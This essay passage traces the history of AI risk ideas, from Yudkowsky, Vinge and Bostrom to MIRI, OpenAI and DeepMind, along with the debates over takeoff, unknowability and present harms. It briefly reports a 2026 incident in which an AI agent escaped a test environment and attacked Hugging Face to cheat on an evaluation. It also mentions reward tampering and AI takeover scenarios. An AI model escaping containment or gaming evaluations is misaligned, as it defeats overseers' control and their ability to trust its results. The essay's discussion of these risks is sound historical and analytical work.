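*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes Yudkowsky's forecasts and shows how long he kept the older picture. In 2001 he guessed that his group's AI would pass human level around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he still pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating hardware and accumulated knowledge. Hanson did not foresee today's methods either, and later thought that copies of human brains were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. But his emphasis on computing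 power and knowledge fits what happened better than Yudkowsky's picture does.

Yudkowsky expected a small program partly because the human genome takes up only about 750 megabytes. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter needs two bits. He was right that the instructions for making a mind can be short, since the code that trains a large model is also short. But a trained model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up more than a thousand times as much space as the genome, and developers need vast amounts of data and computing power to set those parameters.

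The essay deliberately picks out Yudkowsky's bad forecasts. He had called the 2001 date only a guess, and he maintains that he came out of the 2008 debate better than Hanson. In a 2023 interview, he admitted a later error, saying that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected such networks to go.

Training AI this way is so expensive that the work moved to large companies, which sold each intermediate model to help pay for the next. As a result, more than a billion people were using AI before there was any clear break in history. The early writers had mostly imagined that the break would come first and the public would find out afterwards.

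### Which arguments depended on the expected route

Some early arguments are much weaker when AI systems are trained rather than designed by hand. Yudkowsky planned to escape a ban by sending programmers underground with encrypted code. Training a large model requires a data centre, which is harder to hide, so a government could enforce a ban on training better than he or Vinge supposed. But a finished model is still a file, and a thief who copies it avoids the cost of training.

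Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI that would improve itself by reading and rewriting its own code. A trained network consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read as a program, and so far networks can't read their own numbers much better than people can. An AI that wants to improve usually has to help train a successor, which takes chips and time. This removes one reason to expect a takeoff in hours. It doesn't undermine Good's argument, which requires only that machines become skilled at designing machines, by whatever method.

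The early writers often imagined a machine that began with no human assumptions, but a model trained on human writing starts with many. It can explain why people marry, and why someone who asks for the answer to a sum would not want the solar system turned into a computer to calculate it. In the terms of *Creating Friendly AI*, training supplies most of the content that a friendly machine needs, but does not guarantee the structure that would make the machine act on what it knows.

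Neither Bostrom's argument that intelligence does not bring good goals nor Vinge's argument from competition depends on hand-written code. Vinge's argument requires only that automation be profitable. His thought experiment about a confined prisoner needs some revision, because he pictured a few masters deciding whether to take a machine's advice. In 2026 a great many people take such advice every day, and many could not easily tell if it was slightly wrong on purpose.

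### Who gets the technology and who answers for it

Several commentators in 1998 thought the discussion had left out society. Sandberg asked who would get the new technology and how quickly it would spread. He noted that enthusiasts and the rich usually adopt a new device first, then adoption rises rapidly and levels off once most people have it. Swedes still called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in 1998, although a sizeable share of the population already owned one.

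Sandberg warned that poor countries could fall further behind even if technology spread to them faster, because new technology might arrive faster still. Suppose a technology doubles in power every year and a poor country gets each version five years late. The country is five doublings behind, so the leaders' version is 32 times as powerful. If the delay shrinks to two years but the doubling time falls to four months, the country is six doublings behind and the leaders' version is 64 times as powerful. He also expected the ability to use information well to matter more than access to it.

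Vinge replied that geography would matter less, and that something like a third world might exist everywhere, "perhaps even city block by city block". He thought new systems would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, however much they had spent on the old ones. AI's rapid spread to a billion people supports his prediction about adoption, but using a chatbot gives people no say in what its developers build next.

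Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all work because people can see what others are doing and hold them to account. He was confident that a society with powerful technology could not last unless accountability improved to match. He gave little reason for this, and an unaccountable government with good enough surveillance might last a long time. His point about accountability applies to AI companies, since outsiders cannot check claims about a model when the company decides what evidence to release.

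Max More brought companies into the discussion, expecting superintelligence to work through them and their planning software. He thought that a single superintelligence, or even a few, would change little. This claim is weaker if the superintelligence is software, because a company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies at once. He also treated companies mainly as a source of delay. They have been slow to reorganize their work around AI, as he predicted, but competition between them has also driven its development.

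These commentators still said fairly little about people who would use AI to harm others. Vinge came closer in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), where he asked whether technology would soon give "irritable individuals the power to kill us all". The misuse that has spread is less dramatic, and it does not require a machine that is superhuman or has goals of its own. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. The agency said the attackers were using existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks.

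In his April 2005 talk, Vinge described a future of "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", which he had first presented in 1996. It would need "spectacular (and malignant)" advances in software. He listed it as an alternative to the Singularity. That now looks like a mistake, because the same AI that might lead to superhuman minds could also read every citizen's messages for a government.

Power has so far gathered mainly in companies. The securities filing behind Fortune's report, dated 2 November 2026, showed that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than most countries produce in a year. Anthropic may never be able to pay it all, and other developers release models that anyone can download, but very few organizations can compete at that level of spending. The early writers often imagined a small laboratory or a secret military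 project, and they did not ask how the public would control a company spending on this scale.

Vinge's remedy was to spread the benefits of intelligence amplification. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he argued that nobody could ban secret military research on amplification, so governments should encourage public research. He called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and hoped that large numbers of thoughtful people could keep watch as events sped up. His friend Mike Gannis had told him that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Wide access guards against one amplified ruler, but it also equips the people behind the attacks that the British agency described.

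### Vinge's second thoughts

Vinge revised his views more openly than most of the others. In his 1998 reply to Sullivan, he wrote that Greg Egan's stories about quantum mechanics had shown him that his optimism might be "homey and conservative". Vinge had expected more intelligence, which was familiar, while Egan imagined advances of a different kind. Vinge was thinking of physics, but his forecasts proved conservative about much more ordinary things. He had favoured intelligence amplification and the internet over AI as routes to the Singularity. The internet did matter greatly, but largely because it supplied the text that developers used to train AI.

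Vinge's 2003 notes also weaken the confidence he had drawn from having four routes to superhuman intelligence. He added that even the biological route relied indirectly on better computers, so a failure in computing could have blocked all four.

In the 2007 talk, Vinge described such a failure in detail. Ever larger software projects collapse, and customers stop buying hardware they can't use properly. Chip-makers slow down, so Moore's law ends without reaching any physical limit, and research that needs faster computers stagnates. By 2040, old programmers in care homes wander about asking where the Singularity is. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In fact, neural networks succeeded, and better software made people want far more hardware. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world's AI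 computing capacity is doubling every seven months.

Vinge did not expect his own scenario to happen, though he called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. Both views would hold if, for example, catastrophe had a 70 per cent chance, the Singularity 12 per cent, and two other futures 9 per cent each. Vinge gave no figures, but he was worried enough about nuclear war to call self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth humanity's best hope of long-term survival.

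By 2010 Vinge had changed his favourite comparison for the Singularity. He had always likened it to the rise of humankind among the animals, with a single kind of mind taking over. He now preferred the Cambrian explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago, because several routes to superhuman intelligence might succeed together. He wondered whether the first minds to arrive would block the rest. He also suggested that machines might want to keep ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup", since a disaster can happen to any kind of being and biological life can survive without factories. A machine that accepted this argument would have a reason to keep some people alive, but it might not need many, and it would have no reason to let them decide anything.

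## What later AI risk research kept and dropped

Vinge revised his ideas in talks and notes. Yudkowsky and Bostrom set up institutions through which the early ideas reached people who later ran AI companies. Two writers can have the same idea independently, so a resemblance between an old text and a new one is weak evidence of influence. Meetings, funding, acknowledgements and citations are better evidence.

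### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". By 2003 Yudkowsky had stopped expecting such an AI to be good by default, and most of the institute's research was about how to make it safe. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said this safety research began in 2000, which leaves out the period when the founders mainly wanted to speed up AI development.

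From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Bostrom, Drexler, More and Kurzweil spoke at the first, at Stanford University. The New Atlantis describes a 2009 panel at which the investor Peter Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". A hostile review of Yudkowsky's latest book in New Statesman (2025) notes that Thiel was one of the institute's early funders.

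In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the money would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". The sale also required the institute to change its name, to avoid confusion with the buyer. MIRI (2013) said it chose a very general name partly because researchers felt awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan". Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the timeline of early arguments as lukeprog, was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

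The new research was mathematical. MIRI (2013) lists four participants in its first workshop, in November 2012: Yudkowsky, two people from Google, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. They worked on a problem that a seed AI would face. Before it rewrites itself, it needs some reason to trust its own reasoning. But the logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal system able to do arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. The four found a partial way around this, by letting the system reason about probability instead of truth:

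If *a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < *P*("*φ*") < *b*) = 1

Here *P*(*φ*) is the probability that the system gives to a statement *φ*, and the quotation marks show that the system is reasoning about that probability. If it gives *φ* a probability of 0.7, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that its own figure lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower limits around 0.7. It does not have to identify the figure exactly, and this slight imprecision avoids the contradiction that Tarski found.

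The result suits a program that can read and reason about its own code, the kind of program Yudkowsky had expected since the 1990s. It is much harder to apply to trained networks. By 2020 MIRI's leaders doubted that their research would succeed in time, and they now want all AI development to stop until someone knows how to make superintelligence safe.

### Bostrom and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom brought the ideas of the Extropians list into a university. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg and later Drexler worked. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that his book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times bestseller. Even so, Bostrom complained in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work on superintelligence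 and drew on science fiction instead.

The book put the old dispute about speed into one formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As with Hanson's self-improving engineer, progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near the human level, and that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

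In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also discussed Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition by name as a way to choose a machine's goals. The book therefore introduced much of the early debate to readers who had never seen the email lists.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has thought since about 2000 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he reached this forecast after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them to Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014.

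Legg had a doctorate in AI and had taken his forecast from Kurzweil, so he did not need Yudkowsky to persuade him that AI was coming. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* notes that Legg had received a prize from the Singularity Institute, but suggests that he came from the same intellectual circle and was not converted by the institute. The institute clearly did introduce him to an investor at a time when few people would pay for such research.

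The written evidence on OpenAI is better. Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who would help to found the company that December, published two posts that a forum member later collected in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts:

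- Muehlhauser was then still running MIRI.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder that had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- Dario Amodei, whom Altman thanked most warmly, later co-founded Anthropic.

Altman went further in February 2023, in a post reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. The post was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky thought companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed. The 2015 posts are more reliable because Altman wrote them before he had a company to defend, and they point to Bostrom more than to Yudkowsky.

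This evidence shows that people who warned about superintelligence helped start two of the companies now trying to build it, but not that AI would have stalled without them. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods by 2012, and large technology companies were already hiring the people who understood them.

### One decisive transition

The early writers mostly expected a single transition that would settle the future. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept this as a possibility, arguing that the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. In 2015, Altman also gave special importance to the first superhuman machine. He wanted governments to require that it harm nobody, watch for other such machines without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.

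In 2015, Altman warned that development might suddenly "go vertical", though he allowed that it could be gradual. By 2025 he had dropped the idea of a sudden jump. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that the takeoff has started and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He argues that progress looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back, but is one smooth curve. AI's progress since 2015 gives him some reason to change his mind, but he also now runs a company that depends on the public accepting each new model.

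Researchers who still expect a decisive advantage now fear it more. In 2002 Bostrom thought a single world power, or singleton, might be the only protection against a gradual loss of human values. In a 2026 discussion under *The Three Filters*, a forum essay on plans for surviving superintelligence, one participant called the same outcome the "nightmare singleton".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the early writers' view of AI altogether. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and cite Bostrom for the view they oppose, in which AI is "akin to a separate species". Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan extended the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organizations to set the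 pace. They accuse many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics of the same technological determinism, arguing that both groups think superintelligence would overcome every other obstacle.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. They ask which parts of a clinical trial a computer simulation could replace and how regulators would have to change. These questions are more useful than an executive's promise that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases or a sceptic's reply that trials take years. But the approach applies better to drugs than to computer attacks, because a program that steals data does not have to wait for a regulator.

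### A first attempt that has to succeed

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that leaves nobody to try again. Yudkowsky has kept this idea and given it more weight. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with launching a space probe. Its example is NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million mission launched in 1992. The probe flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked, letting fuel and oxidizer vapours collect in the lines and explode when the engine restarted.

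The engineers knew a great deal about rockets, but they could not fully test those parts under the conditions of an eleven-month flight. NASA could still learn from the loss, and its next orbiter reached Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky argues that after a similar failure with superintelligence, nobody would be left to build the next one.

The argument does not require a sudden takeoff. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, apparently by Yudkowsky, distinguishes the time when people can observe their failures from the time when "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition between them is gradual, safety methods still need to work on both sides. Suppose developers take ten small steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of a fatal surprise. Their chance of surviving all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, roughly the same as for a single step with an 18 per cent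 risk. Small steps help only if people can survive the early failures and learn something from them about the later ones.

Christiano wrote in 2022 that researchers could learn much about alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, from experiments on weaker systems. An incident in July 2026 supports him to some extent. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an agent built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI shut it down and could then study what had gone wrong, but what it learned came from a system that people could still switch off. The two men agree that experiments are valuable, but they disagree about how much of what people learn this way will still hold for a system that they cannot stop.

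Legg told TIME that there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028. He argued that research had already dealt with many of the difficulties that early writers foresaw, such as getting AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not updated their views. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter, whose 2025 profile appears in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. Legg is right that getting AI to understand values turned out to be easier than expected, though a model can understand a value without acting on it. Yudkowsky's comparison is too strong, because theories of superintelligence, unlike the theory of gravity, have not yet been tested on the thing they describe.

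### Unknowability

Legg still holds something like Vinge's view. He told TIME that he does not know what life will be like if people survive superintelligence, because it is hard "with just human intelligence to know what's going to happen".

Yudkowsky and Soares have largely given up the idea. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents this as one easy prediction about a future that is otherwise hard to foresee. The form of the argument is sound, since people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But the conclusion also depends on three questions that, according to Lawfare, the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned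 AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Altman has moved even further from Vinge. He predicts that in the 2030s people "will still love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". In 1998, Yudkowsky rejected the prediction "People will still want to get married" because it relied on unstated human assumptions. Altman's forecast may well be right if people stay in charge, but he does not explain why they would.

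The word "singularity" has also changed in meaning. MIRI dropped it from its name in 2013, but by 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories were using it in public. Hassabis closed a Google event in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor that he meant "the era that we're in". In July Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity. Both used the word for a period that people can live in and describe, whereas Vinge used it for a limit on prediction.

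AI developers have kept Good's feedback loop. Altman calls current AI tools a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several top researchers left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it.

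### The small careful project

In 2012 the Singularity Institute was still saving money for a small team that would build a friendly AI itself. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of recent books, found a version of the same hope in Bostrom. In Goertzel's reading, Bostrom wanted heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers.

OpenAI founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman instead wanted AI to be widespread. In an interview quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. In the same interview, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said he wanted everyone to have free access to AI, and did not want one entity "a million times more powerful than any human".

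Sharing powerful AI protects people against one owner who wants to rule, but not against a machine that nobody can control. Soares made this objection in 2023, when OpenAI was drafting a promise of wide access to AGI, and compared the idea to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. Altman partly accepts the point in his 2025 plan, which is to solve alignment first and only then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He does not explain what should happen if companies can build it before anyone has solved alignment.

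MIRI has dropped the small project. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack" and that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse. He added that this made no difference and that the law should treat every company the same. By then he thought even a careful team did not know how to succeed.

Many people who worry about AI disagree with Yudkowsky. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a split between MIRI, which makes its case as bluntly as it can, and incrementalists, who hope to reduce the risk through modest rules and research within AI companies.

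### Survival as the measure of success

Altman's 2015 posts follow the early writers closely here. He listed five things that governments should do about superhuman machines, nearly all meant to prevent disaster. The last was to find a framework for a safe and happy future alongside the machines, and of this he wrote, "We don't have to figure this out today."

In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement does not specify what should follow, which helped people with very different hopes to sign it. MIRI still defines its purpose as preventing extinction.

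Elsewhere, the world after the transition has begun to get more attention. Bostrom has written about life after a successful transition, and MacAskill argues that improving the future matters about as much as securing it. *The Gentle Singularity* describes abundant energy, robots that build other robots, and jobs that would look like games to a medieval farmer. But a year after publishing it, Altman said on a podcast that he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. The people building superintelligence had apparently thought much less about its purpose than about how to build it.

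### Other roots

Much AI safety research would probably exist without any of these writers. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and feedback, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. He wrote that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want. His warning about goals came before Good's paper and long before Yudkowsky's, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made it a starting point for his own work.

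Engineers also had practical reasons to study dangerous software, and these didn't depend on machines being more intelligent than their operators. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and others worked out how such accidents happen and how designers can prevent them.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Christiano and colleagues used a cleaning robot to explain several kinds of accident in machine learning. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up, for example, and one hurrying across a room might knock over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. They cited Bostrom's book, but argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without its extreme scenarios.

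The technical content of that paper owes more to machine learning than to the early singularity writers, but the people involved can't be sorted as clearly into those two groups. Christiano had been at MIRI's first workshop, and Amodei had read Altman's drafts. In 2017 the two of them and Legg published a paper with other researchers on training AI from human judgements. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in which a simulated robot came closer to doing a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do one. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into chatbots.

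Training machines on human feedback had roots in earlier, ordinary computer science, but three people with ties to the early debate helped to develop the method. This suggests that the debate influenced who worked on safety, and why, more than it influenced their methods.

Critics of AI safety also have difficulty defining it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replying to people who say their work will destroy the world, complain that the AI safety community has no single text or standard argument to answer. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they regard Yudkowsky as the community's central figure. He is central to the movement's history, but an objection to his certainty doesn't apply to Wiener's warning or the cleaning robot example.

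### The quarrel over present harms

Like many other critics, Gebru and Torres think the early writers' concerns have drawn attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects criticism of the motives behind claims about AGI and of their scientific standing. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warns that quarrelling factions each present their own view as the only way to see AI, and that lawmakers who miss the subtext may overlook the real consequences of their choices.

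In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people, arguing that pursuing it concentrates power in an engineering elite. They prefer a long tradition of using computers to increase human creativity and cooperation. Vinge belonged partly to that tradition, since he wanted software that would make a group more effective than its members. Later AI risk researchers mostly dropped his interest in intelligence amplification, but some of their critics now defend something close to it.

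Yudkowsky accepts that some present harms are real but does not think he should focus on them. He told the New York Times that this would be like asking Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend his time on the Radium Girls. These factory workers fell ill in the 1920s from painting watch dials with radium. Both dangers were real, so the example supports having different people work on each. It also shows the harm that neglect can do, because the women had to sue before anyone took their illness seriously.

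In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI's existential risks crowds out concern about its immediate harms. Their study included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read news headlines about existential risks. These readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The result is evidence against the claim that ordinary readers can hold only one worry at a time, but it does not cover funders and legislators, who have limited money and time to divide between the two.

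Some work addresses both current harms and the risks of future AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for hiring and credit software and also for the most powerful general models. Kapoor and colleagues want to make society's resilience central to managing AI risk. Stronger computer security, for example, would help against today's criminals and against a future machine that escaped. It would help less against a superintelligence that could find flaws faster than people could repair them, which is why Yudkowsky wants to prevent anyone from building one.
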